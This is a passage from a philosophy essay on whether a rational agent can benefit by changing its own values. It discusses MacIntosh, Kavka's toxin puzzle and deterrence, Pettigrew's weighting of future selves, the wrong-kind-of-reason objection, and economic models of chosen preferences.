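| The owner comes to value each sale at an extra 3 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2 |

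Heifetz and colleagues infer that evolution will not eliminate such distortions where agents with higher real payoffs multiply faster. Their result concerns which motives raise real payoffs, and it doesn't require anyone to adopt a motive on purpose. It also doesn't show that the benefit is large. A distortion that helps very little may not justify a deliberate change, and it doesn't help at all if opponents fail to notice it.

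### The smallest change that works

An agent with reason to change its values rarely has reason to change them much. MacIntosh holds that the revision "must be the minimum mutilation required". The new preferences should lead to the same behaviour as the old ones wherever possible, and to different behaviour only in the case that called for the change.

The rule follows from the formula because, once a change is big enough to produce the response the agent wants, any further change adds to the loss without adding to the gain. In the toxin puzzle, someone who came to love nausea in general would get the million and then spend years making themselves ill without gaining anything more. MacIntosh's agent still loves money and still avoids all nausea except what it had to commit itself to in order to be paid. Likewise, the collector need only be content with five of this owner's marbles and can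 still want as many as possible of everybody else's.

The deterrence dilemma shows how narrowly a new preference may have to be defined. Suppose that N comes to prefer retaliating against any attacker. An enemy attacks, and N learns that no threat could have prevented it because the enemy had been committed to attacking all along. Under its new preference, N would still retaliate, causing enormous harm that never had any chance of serving its original aim. MacIntosh recommends a narrower preference, for retaliating only against attackers whom a readiness to retaliate could have deterred. This preference deters the same enemies and exposes N to less harm by its original standard.

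MacIntosh argues that an agent can coherently hate nausea in general and want it from one glass, against the objection that nausea feels the same whoever pays for it. The agent hates nausea by itself but wants a package that also includes the intention formed the night before and the million dollars that came with it. The agent used to be indifferent to this difference and now cares about it. It still treats like cases alike, since it would want to drink again if the billionaire repeated the offer.

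This seems enough to make the preference coherent. Whether such a narrow change will work depends on what others can detect. The billionaire's scanner can detect an attitude to a single glass of toxin, but the lender who distrusts people fond of money probably can't tell whether a borrower has made an exception for this one loan. To reassure such a lender, the borrower may have to care less about money in general, which is a much bigger sacrifice by the borrower's present values.

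A narrow change may also bring others with it. Someone who hates harm tends to hate the things that cause it and the people who inflict it, and may be unable to revise one of these attitudes alone. MacIntosh compares this with learning that it is raining, which changes one's beliefs about umbrellas and wet streets without any special effort. If attitudes are harder to shift than beliefs, the change is still rational as long as its advantage outweighs the effort of shifting all the connected attitudes.

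### When no other agent is involved

So far the gain has come from a lender, an owner, an enemy or a rival, but an aim can also be self-defeating when nobody else is watching. The standard example is the pursuit of pleasure. Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that much of our pleasure comes from satisfying desires for other things, such as knowledge or the wellbeing of friends. A person absorbed in their own enjoyment may let these desires fade and lose the pleasures that depend on them.

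Sidgwick thought this made the pursuit of pleasure "self-limiting" rather than futile, meaning that a sensible pleasure-seeker will to some extent put pleasure out of mind and aim at something else. He thought this was easy enough, since people constantly come to treat means as ends, for instance in their pastimes. Even someone who began by caring only about pleasure could probably acquire other desires, because working hard at almost anything tends to create an interest in it.

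Putting pleasure out of mind changes one's attention but not one's utility function. Coming to care about a friend's welfare for its own sake does change one's values, though it need not mean giving up the original aim. Sidgwick's pleasure-seeker adds new desires while keeping the desire for happiness dominant, and Sidgwick doubted that self-love could go further and abolish itself.

It isn't obvious why aiming at pleasure should be self-defeating. Dietz (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism*, points out that people who care only about doing well at school or in sport normally do better than people who don't, which is what the goal-preservation argument would lead us to expect. Dietz compares three explanations of why pleasure might be different.

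People might end up happier if they aimed at something other than happiness. One possible reason is that they are bad at predicting what will make them happy. For example, they overestimate the benefit of a higher income and underestimate the misery of a long commute. Another is that some of the greatest pleasures, such as love and friendship, are available only to people who care about someone else for that person's own sake. There is good evidence that relationships matter a great deal to happiness. It is less certain that a pure pleasure-seeker can't have them, and Dietz leaves the question open.

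Dietz's explanation, which draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler, doesn't depend on human weaknesses. Suppose that being pleased requires wanting something for its own sake and believing that one has it. A gardener who wants her roses to bloom can be pleased when she sees them blooming. Someone who wants only pleasure can be pleased only if they believe that they have, or will have, pleasure. But that pleasure depends on their first having the belief, so they have no evidence for it, and a rational person doesn't believe without evidence. If this is right, even an ideally rational agent would have to want something besides pleasure in order to get any.

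These explanations fit the formula in different ways. On the second and third, having the new desire makes new pleasures available, whatever the agent goes on to do. This resembles the gain from others' responses, except that the response comes at least partly from the agent's own mind. On the first, the agent's own acts improve, so the "loss" from acting on V becomes a gain. The goal-preservation argument rules this out only for agents that choose perfectly.

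In *Coping with Complexity* (1984), the political scientists Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod modelled an agent that gains in this last way. A factory manager divides a fixed number of hours between production and maintenance, and wants as much output as possible. She believes that x hours of production yield

output = −x² + b̂x

where b̂ is her estimate of how productive the work is. She has the shape of the curve right, but she doesn't know that thieves are taking part of the output. After each round she adjusts b̂ until her equation matches what she got, and then chooses the x that the equation makes best, which is b̂/2.

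Suppose that the true productivity figure is 100 and the thieves take 800 units. The best choice would be 50 hours, which leaves 1,700 units. But the manager blames the missing output on the work itself and lowers her estimate until it settles at 80, so she works 40 hours. Her equation then predicts 1,600 units and she gets 1,600, so she sees no sign that she is making a mistake.

Now suppose she comes to like production work, and each hour of it is worth w to her. She will choose (b̂ + w)/2 hours instead. If w is 16, she chooses 50 hours and gets the full 1,700 units. She is still wrong about the factory, but her new taste happens to cancel the error.

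Cohen and Axelrod let the taste develop through experience. It grows when she has increased production hours and the result is better than she expected:

new w = w + (change in hours / hours) × (surprise / hours)

If she starts at 20 hours with an estimate of 50, w levels off at about 6. She ends up working about 44 hours for an output of about 1,663, which is more than 1,600 but less than the maximum. Output is the right measure because it is what she originally cared about. If her enjoyment of the work also counted, her gain would be unsurprising. Cohen and Axelrod found that changing tastes helped from a wide range of starting points, but not all.

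The manager could not have used MacIntosh's test to decide on this change. To work out that a fondness for production would raise output, she would have to know that she was working too few hours, and then she could simply work more. The collector, by contrast, can understand his situation perfectly and still have no other way to get the marbles. If the manager suspected that her picture of the factory was wrong but couldn't find the error, she could reasonably let her tastes change in response to surprises, because that tends to work.

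## Whether an aim can be served by giving it up

When the collector came to want exactly five marbles, he got exactly five, so the result suited both his old desire and his new one. MacIntosh also describes a harsher offer, in which the owner will hand over five marbles only if the collector comes to hate marbles. If the collector accepts, the owner will force him to take the five marbles when he would rather have none. The force is essential because he would otherwise throw them away without serving his original aim.

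The collector now prefers five marbles to none, which counts in favour of the change, but he can foresee that he will dislike the result. He must frustrate either his present desire, by refusing, or his later one, by accepting. MacIntosh concedes that there seems to be no reason to favour either desire. The change is therefore not "uniquely" rational, and it is too strong to claim that agents should always revise their preferences when doing so would best satisfy their present ones.

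MacIntosh still defends the change. The collector has to choose now, and he does well by his present preferences, which cover everything he now cares about, however much he will mind later. A critic might say that a hatred of marbles fails MacIntosh's own test for preferences, since having it causes the marbles to arrive. MacIntosh answers that dropping the hatred would not get rid of the marbles, because the owner would still force them on the collector. If someone later offered to spare him further marbles in return for another change of preferences, he should change again, but that would not make the original change a mistake.

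If only present preferences count, as this defence holds, the collector has a decisive reason to accept, and the concession that nothing favours either desire was wrong. That concession makes sense only if his later hatred should also count in his decision now. Before asking whether it should, we need to know whether the marbles could still satisfy a desire he has lost.

### Satisfying a preference after it has gone

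According to the timing argument, an agent never fails at a goal it has dropped. The corresponding objection to MacIntosh is that the agent never achieves such a goal either. If satisfying a desire means getting something while one wants it, the collector can't satisfy his desire for marbles by losing that desire, because he no longer wants them when they arrive.

MacIntosh distinguishes satisfying a preference from rewarding the person who had it. A preference is satisfied whenever the thing wanted comes about, even if the person has stopped wanting it, but the person is rewarded only if they still want it. He imagines an adult who inherits his uncle's baseball cards, which he wanted only as a child. MacIntosh grants that the adult is no better off for having them, but holds that the childhood preference has been satisfied.

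MacIntosh interprets decision theory as the view that agents should aim at satisfaction, not reward. An expected-utility calculation uses the agent's present preferences but doesn't require the agent to keep them.

MacIntosh's main evidence is life insurance. A parent who buys it wants her children to be secure after her death, when she will have no preferences at all. If rationally wanting something required wanting to still want it when it happens, she would have to want to be dead and alive at once. If she says she is paying for peace of mind while she lives, MacIntosh replies that her peace of mind is about her children not being poor after she dies, so she must care about that too. A convincing forgery of the policy would also give her peace of mind, but she would not want anyone to sell her one. People who write wills likewise care who gets their property after they die, when they will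 no longer care about anything.

These examples seem to show that one can satisfy a preference after it has lapsed. They don't settle the case of the hated marbles, because the collector will object to the marbles, whereas the dead parent has no objection to the insurance payment. The marbles would satisfy the collector's old preference at the expense of the one that replaced it.

Some desires are also not worth satisfying once a person no longer has them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives an example in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014). Someone who loves Disney water parks can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one, but knows that in twenty years they will no longer like such parks. Pettigrew thinks they shouldn't join, and MacIntosh can agree. The fan presumably wants to enjoy the park, and by then they wouldn't.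 MacIntosh accepts that some preferences are for having a thing while still wanting it, and that nobody can satisfy such a preference by giving it up.

So the answer depends on what the collector wants. If he wants to possess marbles, the harsher offer gets him five. If he wants to enjoy owning them, it gets him nothing he wants, though the original offer would still have got him five marbles he liked. Most real collectors probably want the enjoyment, which may be why the harsher bargain looks unattractive.

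### Three accounts of rational choice

MacIntosh thinks that behind these disputes lie three different accounts of what a rational agent aims at. He gives them abbreviations, but descriptive names are easier to follow:

- **Present preferences:** bring about what one now prefers, whether or not one will still prefer it when it comes.
- **Whole life:** seek the satisfaction of preferences while one has them, treating future preferences like present ones.
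- **Lasting preferences:** seek the satisfaction of present preferences only, and only if one will still have them at the time.

| Account | Come to want exactly five marbles? | Come to hate marbles? | Buy life insurance for the family's sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present preferences** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Whole life** | Yes, since he will be content | Only if he would mind having five less than he would mind having none | No |
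| **Lasting preferences** | No reason to | No reason to | No |

The whole-life account justifies the original bargain by the collector's later contentment, which MacIntosh doesn't count in his own argument. He compares the account to Stoicism, because it favours wanting only what one can get.

The lasting-preferences account allows an agent to change one desire to serve another, but never to serve the desire it is changing. Someone who despises the blues might come to love them in order to win the respect of blues fans, provided she still wants their respect when she gets it. But the account does not allow her to give up her desire for respect in order to earn it, even if people would respect her only once she had stopped caring.

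MacIntosh rejects both of these accounts because they make it irrational to buy insurance or write a will for the sake of what happens after one's death. He also argues that the present-preferences account covers all of means-end reasoning: choosing what one prefers, choosing acts that are likely to bring it about, and taking large risks only for things one strongly wants. Anyone who thinks rationality also requires concern for one's later preferences has to derive that requirement from these principles. On MacIntosh's account, an agent can still be prudent if it now wants its future desires to be met, just as an altruist wants other people's desires to be met.

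The whole-life account, however, makes two separate claims: that future preferences count now, and that satisfying a preference counts only while one has it. The insurance argument challenges only the second. Someone could drop that claim, accept that people have reason to provide for their families after death, and still insist that the collector take his future hatred of marbles into account.

### Giving weight to later preferences

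Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless, so a reason one expects to have later can bear on what one should do today. If reasons came only from present desires, he thought, a person might have good reason to do something today that they know they will have good reason to undo tomorrow. They might also have no reason to prepare for something they know they will want. Nagel found this absurd, and thought the view treated one's future self as less real than one's present self. MacIntosh (2001) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*.

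MacIntosh answers that a foreseen desire can matter in several ways without being a reason in its own right. An agent may care now about satisfying it. Satisfying it may also be a means to something else. For example, a person who plans to write tomorrow may buy food today, without being hungry, because hunger would interrupt the writing. Or the desire may be an obstacle, as when someone most wants a very demanding career but foresees that a desire for children will take hold and ruin it. That person may do better to train for a less demanding career, treating the future desire as a circumstance to plan around.

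In his 1993 paper, MacIntosh also argued that prudence can't always be rational. Suppose someone wants to spend all their money on films, but knows that at fifty they will wish they had saved it for a house. If they had to treat both preferences as present ones, they would prefer the films to the house and the house to the films, and so would have no basis for choosing.

This argument fails if the person can weigh one preference against the other, as two friends with different tastes might do when they choose a restaurant. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops such a theory, treating a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, using a weighted average of the utilities each self gives to the life in question.

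One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values some independence, so she now rates life in the police at 2 and life in conservation at 6. If she joined the police, however, she would probably come to value conformity and rate that life at 18. Conservation work would leave her values unchanged. Let w be the weight of her future self, with her past and present selves sharing the rest. Then

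value of joining the police = (1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 = 2 + 16w

value of conservation work = 6

If only her present preferences count, she should choose conservation. Conservation is still the better choice if w is 0.2, because the police job then scores 5.2. But if w is 0.3, the police job scores 6.8 and becomes the better choice. The change happens at w = 1/4.

The same method can count against a change of values. Suppose the collector rates five marbles at 5 now but would rate them at −15 once he hated them, and rates having none at 0 either way. Accepting the harsher offer is then worth 5 − 20w, where w is the weight given to his future self, so he should refuse if w is above 1/4.

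The choice depends heavily on how Aneri's past, present and future selves are weighted. If they counted equally, the police job would score about 7.3 and she should take it. Pettigrew rejects equal weights because they make it too attractive to adopt values that are easy to satisfy. Someone who could reduce the oppression in their society might score higher by learning to approve of the oppression, which he finds intolerable. He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from one's present ones.

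The philosopher L. A. Paul had raised a similar worry in a reply to the 2014 post. Under Pettigrew's earlier rule, a happily childless woman should have a child if parenthood would make her value her life enough. Pettigrew accepted that conclusion. Paul objected that, to be rational in this sense, the woman would have to replace herself with a person she doesn't want to become.

The averages also require a common scale. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so Aneri's 18 has the same problem as the 7 that the climber would give to quiet Saturdays after taking her pill. If we halved every number belonging to Aneri's later self, the new numbers would represent that self's preferences equally well, but the police job would then need a weight above 4/7 instead of 1/4. Pettigrew discusses several ways to fix a common scale. Without one, the weighted average has no definite value. MacIntosh's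 test avoids this problem because it measures every outcome by the utility function the agent has when choosing.

Krister Bykvist (2006) gives future attitudes an even larger role in *Prudence for changing selves*. He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. He argues that what matters is how they would feel about each life while leading it, and that how they would feel about the life they didn't lead is irrelevant. The collector would therefore compare how much he would mind owning five marbles he hated with how much he would mind owning none while he still loved them.

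But Bykvist asks what would be good for the person, whereas MacIntosh asks what would serve the person's aims. The answers can differ, as they do for the parent who buys insurance and gets none of the money herself. Accepting the hated marbles could be bad for the collector and still be the best way to get what he now wants.

I don't think an agent has to ignore its later preferences to avoid contradiction, or count them to reason correctly about means and ends. Anyone who thinks it must count them needs a further argument, such as Nagel's claim about timeless reasons. But if the question is whether giving up a value can lead to a better result by that value's own standard, a future self's opposition isn't part of that standard, though it may still be a good reason to turn down the bargain.

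### Whether the new values belong to the same person

The collector wants marbles for himself. If preferences define a person, then whoever ends up hating marbles is someone else, and the collector has arranged for that other person, not himself, to get the five marbles.

This objection applies to some aims more than others. MacIntosh imagines a person with a contagious disease who can save others only by burning their own body. If the person wanted strongly enough to save them, this would be rational, even though the person would not be there to see the result. Likewise, the nuclear power N aims to minimise harm, and deterring the attack serves that aim just as well if the power that deters it no longer counts as the original N. The objection is stronger against the collector, because he has to exist in order to own anything.

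MacIntosh tests the objection on an extreme case. Christ wants as little harm as possible, but can prevent an attack only by acquiring the vengeful preferences of Dr Strangelove. MacIntosh accepts that the great difference between the two characters is some evidence that they are different people. But he thinks Christ would survive the change if he made it by reasoning from his original values. New evidence can also reverse a person's beliefs, and nobody concludes that the earlier believer has ceased to exist. MacIntosh thinks responding to reasons in this way is part of what makes someone a person. If an enemy instead wiped Christ's brain with chemicals and conditioned him to love violence, the result would not be Christ.

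Derek Parfit's work suggests a different approach. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) contrasts the common belief that any future person must be either oneself or someone else with the view that this is a matter of degree. In a later example, which Pettigrew retells, a young Russian nobleman signs a document giving the estates he will inherit to the peasants who farm them. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he makes his wife promise not to cancel the document even if he asks her to. Years later he does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is, in an important sense, not the one to whom she made the promise. Pettigrew concludes that two selves are more closely connected the more their values agree. By that measure, Christ and Strangelove are only weakly connected, regardless of how one became the other.

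MacIntosh's contrast between reasoning and brainwashing also involves several differences at once. The brainwashed Christ was drugged, didn't agree to it, and has no reason of his own to change. Yet MacIntosh allows an agent to change its preferences by taking a pill if it can't do so by thought alone. Suppose one collector takes such a pill to get the marbles, while an enemy slips the same pill into another collector's tea. The drug has the same effect on both brains and leaves both men with the same memories and values. It is hard to believe that the first man survives and the second doesn't just because the first took the pill himself.

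The first collector, however, chose the change and is carrying out his own plan. That matters for whether he is responsible for his new values, and perhaps for whether he can regard them as his own. It seems less relevant to whether he still exists. MacIntosh himself accepts that people survive psychoses and mildly irrational changes of mind, so a person can survive a change that didn't come about through good reasoning.

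If a continuing body and memory are enough for survival, both collectors survive. If similar values are necessary, reasoning offers no protection, and survival depends on the size of the change. The collector in the original bargain would then have little to fear, because he keeps almost all his old values. Christ, too, could make the narrowest change that deters the attack and leave the rest of Strangelove's character unchanged.

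## Whether values can change because the change would pay

The collector takes a pill to change his desires so that he can win the marbles. MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational collector wouldn't need the pill, because understanding the offer would be enough to change what he wants. Kavka and others doubt that anyone can come to want a thing just because wanting it would benefit them. If they are right, agents can choose to change their values only if they have a pill or some other tool, and enough time to use it.

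### Direct and arranged change

MacIntosh calls a change direct if seeing that it is appropriate is enough to produce it. Changes of belief are normally direct. A juror who hears conclusive evidence of guilt comes to believe the defendant is guilty without first deciding to believe it or doing anything to herself. MacIntosh thinks an agent can acquire a desire in the same way, by discovering that having it would be advantageous. He sees no more need to explain how the collector gets himself to want exactly five marbles than how the juror gets herself to believe the evidence.

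In an arranged change, the agent does something it expects to alter its desires, such as forming a habit, spending time with different people or taking a drug. Kavka's example is a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college, hoping to pick up the habits and values of harder-working classmates. The student relies on outside influences because deciding to care about work would not produce the change. MacIntosh agrees that people acquire many desires without reasoning, as when they come to like the sound of a dinner bell because food follows it, but it can still be rational to put oneself through such a process.

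Both philosophers accept that an agent can have good reason to arrange a change. They disagree about whether reasoning can produce the change by itself, and everyday cases don't settle this. MacIntosh mentions teenagers who want acceptance and discover that others will accept them only if they stop depending on approval, which most of them find hard. He suggests this might show that human desires are hard to change directly, or only that being a teenager is uncomfortable.

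### Kavka's charge of corruption

Kavka's defender is rational and morally good, and needs a real intention to retaliate. Kavka argues that pledging to strike back would at best give it a disposition to act against its own view of what it has reason to do, which is not a rational intention. To form a rational intention to retaliate, it would need different values, for instance through re-education that made it care more about retribution than about innocent lives.

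Kavka calls this self-corruption, but he argues that a good person may be right to attempt it if enough lives depend on it. He presents this as a paradox because most people believe one should never deliberately make oneself less virtuous. Thomas Nagel had argued that sacrificing one's moral integrity can never be justified, since someone who did the right thing would have kept their integrity. Kavka answers that people can also lose their virtue without doing wrong, by starting a process that later makes them worse people.

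MacIntosh distinguishes three forms that the corruption might take and replies to each:

| What happens to the defender | MacIntosh's reply |
|---|---|
| It becomes disposed to retaliate against its own preferences | This does corrupt its practical reasoning |
| It gains a wish to retaliate and a tendency to act on it, though its preferences on balance still oppose retaliation | This is also a corruption, for the same reason |
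| Its preferences or beliefs change so thoroughly that it prefers, on balance, to retaliate | This is a corruption if it adopts beliefs because they are useful, but not if only its preferences change |

In the last case, the defender with new preferences does what it most wants, so it fails only by the standard of its old preferences. But by that standard, it was right to change them. This seems a good answer to the charge that the defender is irrational.

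It is a weaker answer to the moral charge. Someone who would rather kill millions of people than leave an attack unpunished seems a worse person, however good their reasons for becoming that way. MacIntosh replies that an agent stays moral if it starts with good values and reasons correctly from them, and that an aversion to harm is only "initially" correct. He also points out that a defender whose strongest wish was to avoid corrupting itself would not face the dilemma. But most people care about both their own character and the lives at stake, and for them the usefulness of a vengeful character doesn't make vengeance any better.

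### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose someone offers a woman $1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even. The money gives her a good reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence about the stars, and she can't come to believe it by thinking about the money. Philosophers call the money the wrong kind of reason for believing. The objection to MacIntosh is that he relies on the same kind of reason for desires. If wanting exactly five marbles will bring the collector five, the desire is useful, but that doesn't make five marbles better than six.

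MacIntosh credits a version of this objection to the philosopher Howard Sobel. A rational person who learns that it would be good to want something should apparently come to want to want it, which is different from wanting it. MacIntosh replies that, in the special situations he is discussing, an argument that wanting a thing is preferable is also an argument that the thing itself is preferable. But that is the point in dispute. After deterrence has failed, the defender's original values give no reason to retaliate, even if they gave strong reason to be ready to retaliate.

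His better reply is to contrast preferences with beliefs. Believing something for money is irrational because beliefs should follow the evidence. But a taste for chocolate can't be true or false, so a person who acquires one for money doesn't seem to break any comparable rule. But people do apply some standards to changes in preference. Strohmaier and Messerli say that one shouldn't stop preferring one's partner because of the weather, and that someone whose preferences kept changing in this way might hardly count as a rational agent. MacIntosh could answer that the weather has no connection with the agent's aims, whereas a useful change of values serves them.

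Even if wanting something in exchange for payment breaks no rule, it is unclear how thinking about the payment could produce the desire. Pamela Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) helps explain why. To believe something is to settle whether it is true, and to intend something is to settle whether to do it. The right kind of reason for an attitude bears on the question that the attitude settles. A reward for the attitude bears on whether the attitude would be good to have, and someone who settles that question forms a different attitude, such as a plan to acquire the first. *Controlling Attitudes* (2006) therefore distinguishes controlling an attitude by answering its question from controlling it by managing one's own mind, much as one manages other things. This is close to the difference between direct and arranged change.

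Hieronymi's argument applies most clearly to beliefs and intentions. If desires respond to reasons in the way beliefs do, the payment seems to be the wrong kind of reason for having one. MacIntosh could escape this objection by replying that a basic liking, unlike a belief, may not settle any question. The payment may then be unobjectionable, but there is little reason to expect an argument to change such a liking, so the payment probably won't produce the desire without help.

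Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen show in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004) that it is hard to state exactly what makes a reason the wrong kind. Their example is a demon who will punish people unless they value something worthless. One can redescribe any benefit of an attitude as a feature of its object. The glass of toxin, for example, has the feature that wanting to drink it brings a million dollars. So saying that the demon's threat concerns the attitude and not its object doesn't fully explain why it is the wrong kind of reason.

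They consider the suggestion that the right kind of reason both justifies valuing a thing and is what one values the thing for. The collector's reason isn't what he values the marbles for, because he has to want exactly five marbles for their own sake and not for what wanting them brings.

### Kavka's regress

Kavka raised a further worry when he refereed MacIntosh's paper. An earlier preference justifies the collector's new one, but something must then justify the earlier preference. If the justification is always a still earlier preference, nothing shows that any of these preferences is worth satisfying, and it is hard to see why satisfying them should matter to anyone.

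MacIntosh replies that the chain can stop at a preference that has no justification, such as an inborn love of chocolate. Someone with such a preference doesn't need a reason to care about satisfying it, because having a basic preference for something already involves caring whether it happens.

He adds that the collector comes to want five marbles for their own sake, not merely as a means to something else. MacIntosh also doubts that objective values would help, because a person can believe that something is good and still not care about it.

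This explains why satisfying a preference matters to the person who has it. It doesn't show that the preference was worth having, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a life should rest on worthwhile aims. But the same complaint applies to ordinary decision theory, which also starts from whatever the agent happens to want, so the regress isn't a special problem for changing one's values.

### If only arranged change is possible

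Most of MacIntosh's case survives if direct change is impossible, since his comparison already counts the cost of the process. The agent should also allow for failure. If the process works with probability p, the earlier comparison becomes

net value of trying = p × (gain from others' responses − loss from one's own later acts) − cost

The collector's gain was 8 and his loss was 3, a net gain of 5. Suppose a course of conditioning is as bad for him as losing one marble, works half the time, and otherwise leaves him no worse off if it fails. Trying it is then worth 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, so he should still try. It would not be worth trying if it worked less than a fifth of the time.

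An agent may have trouble estimating p, because how strongly it wants something doesn't determine how easily that desire will change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics by the same amount. Both see a patient die, and neither learns anything relevant from it. Doyle switches to physics and Paris doesn't. Strohmaier and Messerli say this is because Paris is more committed to her preference, meaning that only a more intense experience would change it.

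Arranged change is also likely to be less precise. A student who hopes to pick up her classmates' diligence may pick up their snobbery too, and each unwanted change can add to the loss. The process may also lead to deliberate wrongdoing later, as in Kavka's example of a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang. But the agent doesn't have to rely on the attempt alone. Kavka's defender can bluff while trying to acquire the intention to retaliate, and keep bluffing if the attempt fails.

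### The toxin puzzle as a test

The toxin puzzle is a good test of direct change because its rules rule out most other methods. The person has only until midnight, and Kavka forbids hypnosis. A pill that created the desire to drink would presumably violate the spirit of the rules too.

MacIntosh thinks that an ideally rational person would see that wanting to drink the toxin is worth a million dollars, and would therefore come to want to drink it. They would then intend to drink it, and the scanner would detect the intention. The next afternoon they would drink the toxin because they wanted to, even though the money was already in the bank. If a day's illness is as bad for them as losing $1,000, they end up $999,000 better off by their original preferences.

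The necessary change is small. The person need only swap the first two places in their ranking:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Million, no drink | Million, drink |
| **Second** | Million, drink | Million, no drink |
| **Third** | No million, no drink | No million, no drink |
| **Last** | No million, drink | No million, drink |

Both columns are complete and transitive, so the new preferences are coherent. The person still hates nausea in general.

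Wanting to drink the toxin wouldn't make it any less unpleasant. MacIntosh argues that one can want an unpleasant experience, even for its own sake, and mentions masochists, martyrs and religious people who whip themselves. A martyr, for instance, may think it nobler to save others by suffering than to save them painlessly. These examples make it plausible that someone could want to drink the toxin, but they don't show that the offer would make them want to. The martyr sees something admirable in suffering, and it isn't clear what the toxin drinker would see in being ill.

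MacIntosh earlier answered that the drinker wants a package that includes the million dollars. But the first two rows of the table both include the million and differ only in whether the person drinks and gets ill, so the money can't explain preferring to drink. A person could have the new ranking without contradiction, and perhaps months of conditioning could produce it. It is much harder to believe that someone could reach it before midnight just by thinking about the offer.

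MacIntosh accepts that human psychology may make this impossible. People who can't change this way should plan accordingly, and would be foolish to sign a contract for a house they meant to buy with the million. He thinks they have an excuse but fall short of ideal rationality. One could equally say that being able to want things on demand would be a useful talent, like a perfect memory, and that lacking it isn't a failure of reasoning. In that case, changing one's values would pay in the toxin puzzle but isn't an option. Some philosophers think a person could instead intend to drink the toxin out of resolve, without wanting to.

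### An economic model of chosen preferences

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, assume that people can choose their values and ask which ones they would choose. In their model, a person judges experiences through a "worldview", which can be a mixture of several simpler ones. In each period she chooses what to do now and which worldview to have next. There is no penalty for changing worldviews, but she can't bind her later selves. Each of them will do what its own worldview favours and then choose a worldview for the next period. So when she chooses new values, she also has to accept the behaviour that comes with them.

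She judges a future act partly by her present worldview and partly by the one she will have when she does it:

value of a future act = λ × its value by present worldview + (1 − λ) × its value by future worldview

Bernheim and colleagues call the willingness to give weight to the future worldview "mindset flexibility". A higher λ means less of it.

Suppose the climber can keep her present worldview or adopt a homebody's. The two rate a weekend's activities like this:

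| | Climb | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Climber's worldview** | 6 | 4 |
| **Homebody's worldview** | 5 | 7 |

If she stays a climber, she expects 6 in each future period. If she becomes a homebody, she will stay at home, which she now values at 4λ + 7(1 − λ), or 7 − 3λ. So she changes if λ is below 1/3. If λ were 1, she would compare 4 with 6 and refuse, as she refused the pill. Nobody in this model responds to her values, so she can't gain from others' responses as the collector does. Changing benefits her only to the extent that she counts her later enjoyment, as in Pettigrew's weighted average.

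In the model, people sometimes adopt values that oppose what they now prefer to do. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the woman is 60% climber and 40% homebody. She values climbing at 5.6 and staying at home at 5.2, so she climbs today. But she values a future as a full homebody at 6.1 and a future as a full climber at 5.8, so she becomes a homebody.

If the new worldview makes both activities more enjoyable, the change can be gradual. Suppose it rates climbing at 7 and staying at home at 9, while the climber's ratings are still 6 and 4. With λ at 0.8, she values a complete change at only 5, because it would keep her at home. She won't make that change at once, but a partial change would let her enjoy climbing more. Suppose also that each period counts half as much to her as the one before. Under the formula in Bernheim and colleagues' 2020 online appendix, the weight on her old worldview then falls from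 100% to 71% in one step and slowly to 66% over the next six. It then drops to 50% and finally to zero, at which point she stops climbing.

As with 95%-Gandhi, each of the climber's later selves goes further than an earlier one would have wanted. But she foresees this and still takes the first step, because she cares more about several periods of more enjoyable climbing than about a distant loss.

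A temporary restriction can also change values permanently. In the first table, with λ at 0.5, a full climber would normally stay one. But if each period counts 90% as much as the one before, a ban on climbing for the next four periods is enough to make her adopt the homebody's worldview immediately, because keeping her love of climbing would spoil too many days at home. She still has no desire to climb when the ban ends.

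Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with little mindset flexibility would always end up with a pure worldview rather than a mixture. Liu (2026) disproved this in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*. In Liu's simplest example, a person is divided equally between two worldviews. Each worldview has a favourite act, which scores 1 under that worldview and −3 under the other. A compromise scores 0 under both. Either favourite act therefore scores −1 under her current mixture. If she gives weight λ to her current worldview and 1 − λ to the one she would adopt, converting fully to one side is worth (1 − λ) − λ, or 1 − 2λ. When λ is above 1/2, this is less than the 0 she gets from the compromise, so she keeps compromising forever, even though she could adopt a pure worldview without any penalty.

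The result depends on the two worldviews agreeing exactly about the compromise. Liu also proved that if, for each act a person might choose, one worldview rates it higher than all the others do, she will approach a pure worldview in any stable pattern of choice the model allows. But if the worldviews disagree only slightly about the compromise, she may keep choosing it for a very long time before that happens.

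## Changing values to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas

A player in a prisoner's dilemma gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2 by visibly changing its preferences so that it wants to cooperate with cooperators. But several sets of preferences fit that description, and most turn out badly. Some let other players exploit the player who adopts them, and others give two well-meaning players no definite reason to cooperate.

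### Sen's two rankings

In 1974 the economist Amartya Sen described two ways a moral person might rank the outcomes. The table compares them with the selfish ranking. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. The player's own act comes first, so DC means the player defects while the other cooperates.

| | Selfish | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | DC | CC | CC |
| **Second** | CC | DC | CD |
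| **Third** | DD | DD | DC |
| **Worst** | CD | CD | DD |

Someone with the assurance ranking wants to do whatever the other player does, while someone with the other-regarding ranking prefers to cooperate regardless. Sen pointed out that if both players acted on one of these rankings and cooperated, each would get 3 by selfish standards instead of 2. He concluded that people should encourage one another to have such preferences, or at least to behave as if they had them.

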